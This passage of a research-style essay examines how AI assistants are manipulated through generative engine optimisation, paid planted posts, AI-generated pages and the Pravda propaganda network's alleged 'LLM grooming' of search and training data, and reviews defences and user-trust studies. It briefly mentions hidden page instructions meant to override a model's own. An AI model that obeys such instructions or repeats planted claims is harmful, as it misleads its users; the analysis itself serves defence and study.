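Language models have made it easy to fill a data void. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They ran the text of the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. It classed about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. All four assistants cited such pages, and the share was highest for questions about the environment.

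A page flagged as AI-generated may still be accurate and honest. A charity may have used a model to tidy up an accurate leaflet, or the detector may have misclassified human writing. The finding matters more because AI-generated pages can make a claim look corroborated when it isn't. An assistant that finds five pages in agreement may treat them as five sources, although one person with a language model can produce all five in a few minutes. Allaham and Diakopoulos also cite research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. AI-generated pages can fill any gaps this leaves in the available material.

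### The trade in favourable answers

Generative engine optimisation means writing or placing web content so that AI answers are more likely to use or favour it. Much of it is harmless, such as when a train operator helps passengers by putting its strike timetable in plain text at the top of a page.

Early research suggested that the way a page is written could strongly influence generated answers. Aggarwal and colleagues, who introduced the term "generative engine optimisation", found that features such as quotations and statistics affected whether a source appeared in an answer. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) describes attacks that steered models towards a chosen product. Some were openly malicious, but others only made a page appear to be the most relevant to the question. Websites are routinely advised to match their pages to what people search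 for, so it is hard to separate optimisation from manipulation. A search company would often have to establish whether a persuasive claim was true before treating the page as an attack.

Most of this early work gave the model a fixed set of pages and so skipped retrieval. Later tests found smaller effects from wording. According to *C-SEO Bench* (2025), rewriting a page to appeal to a language model did little to improve its place among the citations, while a higher position in the search results did much more. The gains also shrink as rivals adopt the same techniques, because a page can move up in an answer only if another moves down. *CC-GSEO-Bench* (2025) reports that no single manual technique works best, since the effect depends on the topic and on what the user wants. A business may therefore get little from paying for rewriting alone and more from paying for placement on sites that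 assistants already use.

Firms sell both services. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers, with English-language ones charging from $29 to $2,500 a month. They also paid one Chinese vendor $14 to promote an imaging technique that did not exist. In 28 minutes the vendor placed 13 posts on five public sites, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated commercial subjects. Within an hour, Doubao had cited one of the posts and repeated the made-up details. Its answer linked to a public post with no sign that anyone had paid for it, so readers could not see that it was a promotion. This was a single purchase on a subject with no competition, so it does not show how often such services succeed with a real brand.

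Ordinary businesses are already doing this. Germain told Scientific American about a study of searches for the best product or service of some kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first. Gizmodo lists other examples he found, including answers about Turkish hair transplant clinics and gold investment accounts that came from the promoted companies' press releases. One brand of cannabis gummies got an AI answer to say falsely that its products had no side effects.

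*AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a test by the company Podqi, which used shopping questions covering about 151 brands. Sites that impersonated real shops, posed as defunct ones or sold knock-offs appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Only 9% of those answers warned the shopper away, while 57% recommended the site. The problem was worst for smaller brands, perhaps because they have fewer genuine pages to compete with the fakes.

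An assistant is more likely to mislead readers about an obscure falsehood than a well-known one, because fewer articles expose it. Few people write about a fake shop that opened last week, for example, so an assistant can find less evidence against it than against the foreign propaganda in the NPR and NewsGuard experiment.

### How this differs from search spam

People have always tried to trick search engines. Assistants in search engines face the same problem but also benefit from the existing defences, because a page that Google's spam filters remove from the index cannot reach an AI Overview either. *C-SEO Bench* found that search ranking matters more than wording, which suggests that these defences still provide much of the protection.

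With a list of links, though, a spammer's page must rank high enough for people to see it, and then someone must click on it and believe it. A reader who sees that Thomas Germain has ranked himself first on his own website has an obvious reason to doubt the ranking. An assistant can remove that clue by restating the claim in neutral prose. It may link to the site, but the reader has to notice the link and work out who owns the page.

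The page may not need to rank as high, either, because AI Overviews often cite sites that don't appear on the first page of results. A page that few people would have found through ordinary search can therefore supply a sentence in the answer at the top of the screen. Search specialists told Germain that the tricks now working on AI tools would not have worked on ordinary search, though he gives no measurements to support this.

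Some pages also contain instructions, hidden from human visitors, that are meant to override the model's own. This is a separate security problem from publishing false or promotional text.

### The companies' replies and defences

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about the problem and were working on it. Liu and colleagues sent their findings to all ten companies or product teams. Those behind ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google's AI search, Doubao, Qwen and Kimi replied that they would take the findings into account in future development.

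Google's spam policies now count "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam, and sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. PPC Land (2026) reported that Google added the wording on 15 May 2026 without creating any new rules. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* connects the change with the BBC investigation, but Google says it only clarified rules it was already enforcing.

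The older rules cover several of the practices described here. They forbid hidden text, paid links that pass on ranking credit, and mass-producing pages of little value to influence rankings, whether or not AI wrote them. Another rule forbids placing outside material on a respected site mainly to benefit from its ranking, such as a casino advertisement on a medical site. That rule makes exceptions for forums, comment sections and press release services, provided nothing else is wrong with them. Banning all such material would remove much honest content, but the exceptions include the kinds of page that Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov altered and that Germain identified as sources for the answers about clinics.

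The penalty also depends on where the reader is. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), published on 28 August after talks with the European Commission, changed how the company enforces the rule on borrowed rankings in the European Economic Area (EEA). Elsewhere, Google's reviewers can penalise the offending pages. In the EEA, Google may instead rank those pages separately from the rest of the site, so they lose the benefit of the site's reputation but can still appear on their own merits.

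Technical defences do not reliably distinguish planted texts from sincere ones. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested three programs that detect unnatural language, and none scored above 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The planted advertisements were smoother than ordinary Reddit posts, so a filter that rejected clumsy writing would have removed real users' posts instead. Checking the finished report did not help either, because adding one recommendation left the rest of the report almost unchanged.

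*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) describes a defence in which the model judges how reliable each search result is before citing any. It can accept a result as evidence, keep it only as fallback support or discard it. This would let the model leave out an unreliable page even when it is the only one on a subject, as the hot dog question required. But the model would still have to recognise a bad page from its text, and Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov estimated that screening every retrieved page would take 33% to 61% more model calls.

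Blocking forums and similar sites stops attacks that go through them. In the same study, blocking reduced one agent's sources from 12.5 to 10.2 per question and lowered the average quality score of its reports only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers doubt that the score captures what readers lose when first-hand accounts disappear. Blocking also would not have stopped Germain, who used his own website. Moderators can instead help stop attacks that go through forums. Those of one Reddit community about medical supplements changed their practices after recognising that people were planting recommendations there.

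Liu and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that assistants could give less weight to very recent posts on open sites and look for clusters of similar pages that appear at the same time. A delay of a few days would do little harm to readers looking for product recommendations but a lot to readers looking for news, because a genuine event also produces dozens of similar pages within an hour, and the first accurate account of a derailment may be a passenger's post.

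## Russian propaganda in AI answers and the dispute over its cause

The usual example of planted pages in news answers is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. Researchers broadly agree that AI assistants sometimes cite these sites and repeat their stories. They disagree about how often this happens and whether the network's owners intended it.

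### What the network publishes and who reads it

VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign information operations, described the first of these sites in February 2024. A year later, the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 97 distinct sites across 182 domains and subdomains. Most target a country or a language, but one is about NATO and another about Emmanuel Macron. Software copies all their content from Russian state media such as RT and TASS and from pro-Russian Telegram channels, translates it and posts the same text on many sites. The translations can be poor. A page for readers in Taiwan spelled BRICS, the group of emerging economies, as "BRIKS", following the Russian spelling.

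The best-known figure for the network's output is 3.6 million articles a year. The American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that studies disinformation, picked ten sites at random in January and early February 2025 and counted what each published in 48 hours. It then scaled up the average of 213 articles to 97 sites and a full year. The estimate is rough because a single Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the articles in the sample. The group thinks the true number is higher, since the American site, which was not in the sample, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. But the estimate counts every copy of an article separately. It is also a rate for early 2025, although NewsGuard later gave it as the network's output in 2024.

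Hardly anyone visits the sites. The American one had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. Readers may still meet the material elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages, mostly in Russian and Ukrainian. (DFRLab is the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.)

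### What the owners want

The American Sunlight Project inferred from this that the network mainly targets software. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing material in bulk so that it ends up in the training data of language models. It also considered two other motives that could coexist with the first: filling the web with pro-Russian content, and making claims more believable by exposing people to them in several places.

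The argument for grooming rests largely on how hard the sites are for people to use. They have no search function, pictures overlap the text, and scrolling sometimes fails, while RT's site is polished and easy to use. VIGINUM had also found that the network optimised its pages for search engines. But a low-cost automated operation that nobody checks would produce much the same sites, and search engine optimisation was common long before chatbots existed.

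The group's argument from timing is weaker. The group says the network started in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, but a footnote in the same report gives early 2022 as the founding date. NewsGuard dates the launch to April 2022, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*. If either earlier date is right, the network began before ChatGPT was released, although its owners could have changed their aims later.

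In the NewsGuard report *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) present the network's intent to influence AI as confirmed. They quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but not that the network's owners were acting on it.

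Leaked files from another Russian operation, the private firm Social Design Agency, give more direct evidence of such plans. The 73 files date from May 2023 to April 2026 and describe Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks meant to shape how people understand politics and how chatbots present it, according to beSpacific's *Russia’s Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality*, which draws on Bloomberg reporting. osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections* describes a planned German database of more than 200,000 pages, intended partly for training AI platforms such as ChatGPT. Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, assumes that the leak is genuine, though RBC-Ukraine notes that most of the documents do not carry the agency's logo. The files make it more plausible that Russian operators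 try to groom language models, but they do not establish that the Pravda network does so or that anyone has succeeded.

### Why one test found 33% and another 5%

NewsGuard's audit in March 2025 found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time. Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported that only 5% of the answers in its test supported such claims.

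| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | Ten, including ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral's Le Chat | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok |
| Questions | About 15 false stories that the network had spread | 13 questions: five from NewsGuard, three on broad claims, five on details found only in pro-Kremlin sources |
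| Repetition | Not given in NewsGuard's summary | Four times each in Manchester and in Bern, for 416 answers |
| Scoring | Repeats the claim, debunks it or neither | Supports the claim or not; links to a Pravda site or not |
| Result | 33.5% repeated, 48.2% debunked, 18.2% neither | 5% supported, 8% linked to a Pravda site |

Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards and did not publish the full set. If so, its result would be hard to apply to ordinary users. They also say that NewsGuard mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation, but the breakdown reported by The Decoder lists debunked claims as a separate category.

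The 33% is also a weak measure of the network's own influence. The sites copy everything they publish, so a chatbot that repeats one of their stories may have found it on RT or Telegram. Sadeghi (2025) notes in *AI and Data Voids* that NewsGuard had already measured a rate of 31.75% in 2024 for stories from a different Russian operation, Storm-1516. The two rates are nearly the same even though the operations use different methods, so the cause may be something common to both cases, such as the way NewsGuard writes its questions.

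Some features of the second test tend to lower the measured rate of support for false claims. Each question, such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of links. This wording does not assume that the story is true, and the request for links may prompt the chatbot to check. The scoring was also lenient towards vague answers. Ten answers cited a Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports" about a false claim, and these counted as not supporting it. Counting them as support would raise the rate from 5% to about 7.5%. The researchers also ran their test nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its results, which gave fact-checkers and AI companies time to react.

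Obscure questions do not explain the gap, because ten of the 13 questions in the second test were obscure too. Even if all 21 false answers came from those ten, the share of false answers to them would be 6.6%. The wording of the questions, the choice of chatbots and the date of the test are more plausible explanations, but nobody has varied them one at a time.

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) gives some idea of how much a question's wording affects the sources chatbots cite. For this investigation, conducted for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about five aspects of the war in Ukraine. Each topic had a neutral question, a slanted one and one the study calls malicious, which asked for material to support a fixed opinion, such as "sources about Ukrainian refugees plotting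 terrorist attacks". The chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to slanted ones and 24% of answers to malicious ones, or about 18% of the 300 answers overall.

These rates measure how often assistants cited the sources, not how often their answers were false. An assistant that explains the Russian position may have good reason to link to a Russian ministry. Only two of the links in the investigation led to the Pravda network, but ISD did not test Copilot, so this does not necessarily conflict with the findings of Alyukov and colleagues. In their test, Copilot produced 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links and Grok the other six, while ChatGPT and Gemini produced none.

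### The same question, asked again

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. This matters more for disinformation than for most subjects, because one reader may get a correction and another a false story. In October 2023, Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues asked Perplexity and the predecessors of Gemini and Copilot 28 questions about the war in Ukraine, four times each (*Stochastic lies*, 2024). In some comparisons between runs of the same chatbot, more than half of the answers differed in accuracy.

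The variation was smaller in the 2025 test by Alyukov and colleagues. Repeated answers from ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok differed on a false claim 3–4% of the time on average. Gemini's differed 17% of the time, and 38% for some pairs of runs. Links varied less than claims. On three of the questions, Copilot linked to a Pravda site in all eight runs, four in each city.

The problem persists. In October 2026, the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates websites for disinformation risk, published *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*. Its researchers asked Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Some answers reported no evidence for the claim, some repeated it with a warning, some attributed it to the Russian defence ministry without comment, and some stated it as fact.

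### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite the Pravda network because reliable pages on some subjects are scarce, a problem known as data voids, and that there is little sign of successful grooming. All 34 answers with Pravda links came from narrowly worded questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and none came from the three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine.

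The pattern is suggestive, but the sample is much smaller than 416 answers implies, because the researchers repeated the same 13 questions. Pravda links appeared for five of them, all among the ten narrow ones. If five of the 13 were drawn at random, the chance that all five would be narrow is:

(10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) ÷ (13 × 12 × 11 × 10 × 9) ≈ 0.20

So this split would turn up about one time in five even if narrow wording made no difference.

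Links to Pravda also do not account for most of the false answers. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 and never linked to the network, and only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the models invented the false claims.

NewsGuard's side accepts much of the argument about data voids. Sadeghi reports that chatbots do well on heavily covered events, such as the Bucha massacre, which all but DeepSeek identified as a Russian atrocity. Chatbots do badly on obscure stories, such as the death of a Danish F-16 instructor who never existed. The two sides still disagree about whether someone fills the gaps on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues doubt it, since the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a publisher that copies everything will fill many gaps without targeting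 them, and operations such as Storm-1516 invent stories that nobody else could have covered.

Propaganda can reach AI answers through search or through training data. Pages found through search depend on data voids whatever the publisher intended, so researchers cannot infer the motive from the answers alone. Grooming in its original sense works through training data, where the two explanations make different predictions.

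| | Grooming through training data | Data voids in search | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-covered stories | Some false answers, if the copies outweigh reliable coverage | Very few false answers | Very few, in small tests |
| Obscure stories | More false answers | More false answers | More, which fits both |
| Search switched off | False claims remain | Claims that came from search disappear | No direct test |
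| Over time | Claims appear with newly trained models and outlast the pages | Claims appear soon after publication and fade as reliable coverage arrives | Partial and indirect |

Switching search off would be the most informative test. Alyukov and colleagues did not control whether each chatbot searched, so the chatbots' answers mix material from training data with material from search results.

There is a little evidence about how the answers have changed over time. In November 2025, Alena Radina of the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) put two of NewsGuard's questions to ChatGPT and Copilot. Both dismissed the stories as false and linked to fact-checks. If data voids are the cause, this should happen once fact-checkers have written about a claim, but two questions are very few and the models had also changed.

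Removing the network's sites from search results may not remove its stories. When NewsGuard repeated its audit in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same claims from other pro-Russian sources. GDI got a similar result with Claude Sonnet 5 by blocking 191 sites. The number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 and 13 of 34. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect.

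### Has the material reached the training data?

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) is the closest look at the training route. The lab searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A single monthly release contains around 2 billion items, so even 40,000 pages would be about 0.002% of one release.

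A model may not have learned from a page in the archive, because developers filter the data first. DFRLab tested this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that continues text instead of answering questions. Given the opening of a 2023 RT article about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed it almost word for word. The archive had stored that article at least 17 times. But the lab could not get the model to reproduce anything from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

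The test could not settle the question for Pravda, because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed. Reproducing an article is also different from endorsing it, and a chatbot built on the same model might identify the claim about laboratories and reject it.

DFRLab nonetheless expects the Pravda pages to skew future models. It is most worried about freely downloadable models from smaller developers, who rely more on public archives and may filter them less carefully. Some developers do filter out propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers excluded the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from its training data.

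Chance plays a part too. DFRLab also looked at Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media under other names. Common Crawl had stored many of their pages without the text, because it loads only when a browser runs the page's code. The text of press releases on the same sites was stored, and Llama could reproduce one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN almost verbatim.

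### Tests in 2026, other states and other languages

Later tests also produce very different rates, largely because they select different questions. GDI built all of its questions from data voids. Of the 128 answers each model gave about false or contested claims, Claude repeated the claim in 70% and Mistral in 71%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all 128 answers. The study shows how assistants answer questions about data voids, but it has no questions on well-covered topics for comparison.

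The British think tank Demos tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group. Demos took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and collected 3,000 answers from five models, according to Euronews (2026). About one in six answers supported or amplified the claim, 31% used it without mentioning its source, and 52% refuted it, InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepts the finding but objects that it does not show that anyone built the sites to rig AI answers. The objection is supported by the fact that the foundation dates from 2021, before ChatGPT.

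For their propaganda experiment in July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. They asked about each story twice, once neutrally and once as if it were true, and the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They also tested ordinary search, which they counted as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. By that standard, chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries on results pages failed more often.

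Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, but Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of theirs. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the supposed failures gave useful context and links. Corrections can also come late in an answer. Meta AI attributed a fabricated story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph.

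State media can also appear in answers without anyone planting it. FDD (2026), a report by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found what it calls state-aligned propaganda in 57% of answers. That broad category includes Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency as well as China Daily. FDD's explanation is that these outlets publish a great deal, reach a global audience and are easy to access. Many are also open about who they are, which makes them a different problem from sites that hide their origin. An investigation by Reporters Without Borders, described in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026), found that most chatbots still gave users access to content from RT and Sputnik, despite EU sanctions banning both outlets.

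The evidence on language is mixed. ISD found only small differences between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, all large languages with plenty of reliable coverage of the war. Russian sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers in Spanish and Italian, and 9 of 60 in French and German. Sadeghi cites tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic and the Nordic languages, which have less competing coverage. State control of the press can affect the tone of answers as well as their citations. NPR describes a study in Nature in which models described China's government more positively when researchers asked in Chinese than in English, with a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. Alyukov and colleagues and NPR asked all their questions in English, so their results may understate the problem for people who ask in Finnish or Gaelic.

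## Whether users trust, check and are swayed by AI answers

A false story in an AI answer does little harm if the reader doubts it or looks it up. Surveys mostly ask whether people trust AI, but someone may tell a pollster that AI is unreliable and still act on the summary at the top of the page. Someone else may trust an answer but discover the mistake after opening one of its links out of interest. Researchers therefore need separate evidence on whether people check answers and whether the answers change their minds.

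### What people tell surveys

The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Only 20% of the public trusted news from AI chatbots, the Reuters Institute found, compared with 37% who trusted most news most of the time. The figure was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. If the users are the 10% who turn to chatbots for news every week, the overall figure follows from the other two:

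0.10 × 44% + 0.90 × 17% = 19.7%

So the 20% mostly reflects the opinion of people who do not get news from chatbots.

Users may trust chatbots more than non-users do because people who already trusted them were more likely to start using them. The Reuters Institute favours this explanation because opening a chatbot for news is still a deliberate choice. Countries with more trust in chatbots also use them more, and the correlation is much stronger than for social media, where people often come across news while doing something else. But trust may also grow with use, and the institute takes the 44% as a sign that users think chatbots perform reasonably well. People who stopped using a chatbot after noticing a mistake would also count as non-users, which would widen the gap in trust between the two groups. A survey conducted only once cannot separate these explanations. Users' good experiences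 also don't prove that the answers were accurate, since users may not have noticed the errors.

In an August 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 53% of Americans who had seen AI summaries in search results had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot, and 46% had little or no trust. One in five found them very or extremely useful, and about half found them somewhat useful. Trust was higher among people with high incomes (63%) than among those with low incomes (50%), and almost the same for Republicans and Democrats.

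Pew's 53% includes people who report only "some" trust, which is a low bar, and the two surveys differ in countries and subject. The figure therefore does not show that people trust search summaries more than chatbots.

### The same text with and without an AI label

When a survey asks about AI in general, respondents may have different answers in mind, some wrong and some useful. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, instead had 4,927 American adults judge particular answers in March and April 2024. The text came from an early version of Google's AI Overviews and covered nine subjects, including gun control, inflation and vaccines.

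One group saw the text as an AI answer without links. Another saw the same text as a featured snippet, the extract from a web page that Google often shows above its results, and the researchers told this group that AI had not written it. Four more groups saw the AI version with something added. Everyone rated each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. The trust score is the average of the five ratings, with the bias rating reversed. The table shows how each group's ratings differed from those for the plain AI answer.

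| Version of the answer | Trust | Willingness to share it with a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Shown as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| AI answer with links to sources | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| AI answer with doubtful statements highlighted | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| AI answer with the share of users who found it helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| AI answer with an explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |

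Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less than ordinary search, but the gap was tiny. When they randomly reassigned participants to groups 500 times, more than a quarter of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large (p = 0.27). Their original analysis probably overstated its certainty because it treated all 44,343 ratings as independent, although each person gave nine. The gap in willingness to share passed this test, unlike the gap in trust (p = 0.02). An AI label may make people less willing to share an answer, but this experiment provides little evidence that it makes them believe the answer less.

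Graduates, people with jobs in technology and frequent users of AI trusted the AI answers more than others did. Republicans also trusted them more than Democrats did, but Pew did not find this difference the following year.

### Links raise trust even when they are wrong

Links to sources raised trust by 0.09 points. The increase passed the shuffling check (p = 0.03) but was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings vary.

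Li and Aral tested whether link quality mattered by replacing one link in some answers with a bad one. The replacement was broken for five questions and led to an irrelevant page for two. The bad link lowered trust by an estimated 0.02 points, which could easily be due to chance. Given the margin of error, the drop could be as large as about 0.05 points, so users probably still trusted answers with a bad link more than answers with no links.

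This was a mild test, because the answer's other links still worked and readers had to open the bad one to discover the problem. Google's inflation answer is more worrying, because links raised trust in it too, even though it gave remedies for deflation (higher government spending and lower taxes) and cited an article about how governments fight deflation.

Links had a larger effect on people without a degree and people who did not work in technology. These groups also trusted AI answers less to begin with, so links seem to reassure the most doubtful readers.

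Made-up helpfulness ratings also affected trust. In one group, each answer included a line giving the percentage of users who had found such information helpful, but the researchers had picked the percentage at random. Trust was 0.21 points lower when the figure was between 5% and 35% than when it was between 65% and 95%, a difference more than twice the effect of adding links.

### Who checks, and why

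In 27 markets, the Reuters Institute asked people who open news sources from chatbots, search engines or social media why they do so. The most common reason on all three was wanting more detail, given by 51% of chatbot users, 59% of search users and 60% of social media users. Chatbot users were more likely than the others to say they wanted to verify the news or find out more about the source. This is mildly encouraging, although people may describe themselves as more careful than they are, and the figures exclude people who never click.

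*AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes interviews that Nick Hagar and colleagues at Northwestern University held with twenty people who use AI for news. All of them preferred AI to going directly to a publisher, even though they knew its answers were imperfect. They found it more convenient and less biased, and they disliked the adverts and paywalls on news sites. They scanned the citations for outlets such as CNN or the New York Times, often without clicking. Some said that their trust in CNN carried over to the AI, which they called "a transitive property".

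That reasoning works only if the assistant has reported CNN correctly, which the reader has not checked. The public broadcasters' assessment found cases where assistants named an outlet as the source but linked to a different site or gave no link, so a familiar name is weak evidence that the answer reports that outlet correctly. Hagar's participants used AI to get a quick idea of a subject but still went to established outlets for important stories. The study had only twenty participants, so it can't show how common these habits are.

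### What happens when nobody checks

The clearest picture of overreliance, or following a tool even when it is wrong, comes from an experiment about buying cars. For *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 Americans in spring 2023 to make five choices, each between two SUVs for a delivery business. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length. Some participants had a search engine that returned links from Bing, and 51 had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model with no web search.

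In the first four rounds, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time. The people using GPT-3.5 took 1.6 minutes per choice on average, compared with 3.4 minutes for those using the search engine.

For the last round, the researchers picked a vehicle that the model tended to get wrong, the Toyota 4Runner. The model often gave its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier vehicle look like the smaller one. Of the people using GPT-3.5, 47% chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using the search engine. All 27 people who received a wrong answer chose the wrong vehicle, and all 24 who received a right answer chose the right one. Nobody who saw the oddly small figure asked about it again. Afterwards, the two groups rated their tools almost equally reliable.

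People who always follow an assistant make as many mistakes as it does. In the last round, about 7% of people using ordinary search chose wrongly, so those who always followed a model with a higher error rate would have made more mistakes, though they would have finished sooner. The threshold for news would be different, because headlines in ordinary search results can mislead people too.

Participants in the experiment had little opportunity or reason to check the answers. GPT-3.5 answered as a standalone model, so there were no links to open, and participants could only ask it another question. They received a fixed $4 regardless of how well they chose, whereas someone buying a car with their own money would probably take more care. An assistant built into a search engine would have offered links, which let users check an answer but also, as Li and Aral found, make it look more trustworthy.

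### Warnings that prompt people to check

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tried to make errors easier to see. They gave 120 people an older model, GPT-3, and coloured its figures according to the probability the model gave them. Figures with a probability of 50% or less appeared in red. On the question the model was likely to get wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, 53% with red alone, and 58% when the more probable figures also appeared in green.

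The colours worked by getting people to ask again. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), the earlier version of the paper, counts follow-up questions from people who put the whole comparison to the model in one question and got a wrong answer. Only two of the 19 who saw no colours asked anything useful afterwards, compared with 15 of the 31 who saw them.

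However, the set-up favoured the warnings, because the researchers had arranged for the first answer to be wrong and for later ones to draw on correct figures, so asking again helped. A warning based on the model's probabilities also misses any error to which the model assigns a high probability. Many news errors are probably of this kind, because the assistant has taken an outdated figure from a real page.

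Warnings can also make a product look worse. Li and Aral coloured statements orange in some answers if Google had found conflicting information or nothing relevant. Some of these answers also had green statements, which other pages supported. Trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange than for answers with both colours. If people saw the two versions about equally often, the orange-only answers account for nearly all of the average 0.16-point drop in trust. The readers responded sensibly, since the orange marked claims that other pages contradicted. But a company that judges its assistant by how much people trust or share its answers would have a reason to leave such warnings out.

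### Biased rankings and undecided voters

Researchers studied whether search results could sway people long before the results contained AI summaries. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015), Epstein and Robertson reported five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. They found that biased rankings could shift voting preferences by 20% or more, and that the bias could be disguised so that people showed no awareness of it. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2018), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues replicated the effect, with a shift of 39%, as part of a series of experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries.

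These percentages measure growth in the number of people who favour the promoted candidate, not the share of voters who change their minds. Suppose 50 out of 100 undecided voters lean towards a candidate before they search. A shift of 39% brings the number to about 70, so roughly 20 people in 100 have changed their minds. If a tenth of all voters are undecided and every one of them sees the biased results, the candidate gains about 2% of the total vote, which could still decide a close election.

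Writing for the research group AlgorithmWatch, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig criticised the study in *Watching the watchers*. She contrasts the 20% in the paper's summary with Epstein's claim in articles and interviews of "as many as 80%" of voters in some demographic groups. The higher figure applies only to the most easily influenced groups.

Epstein (2016), in *The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections*, went further and suggested that Google had already been determining the results of more than a quarter of the world's national elections. The experiments cannot support this, because they measured the effect of deliberately biased rankings and did not test whether Google's rankings were biased or which candidates they favoured. Voters outside a laboratory also hear from campaigns, newspapers and their families.

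The narrower finding, that the first item on the page has extra influence, is more relevant to AI. A ranked list can favour a side only by placing its pages higher, whereas an AI summary appears at the top and its text can include arguments for that side.

### A one-sided summary on a balanced page

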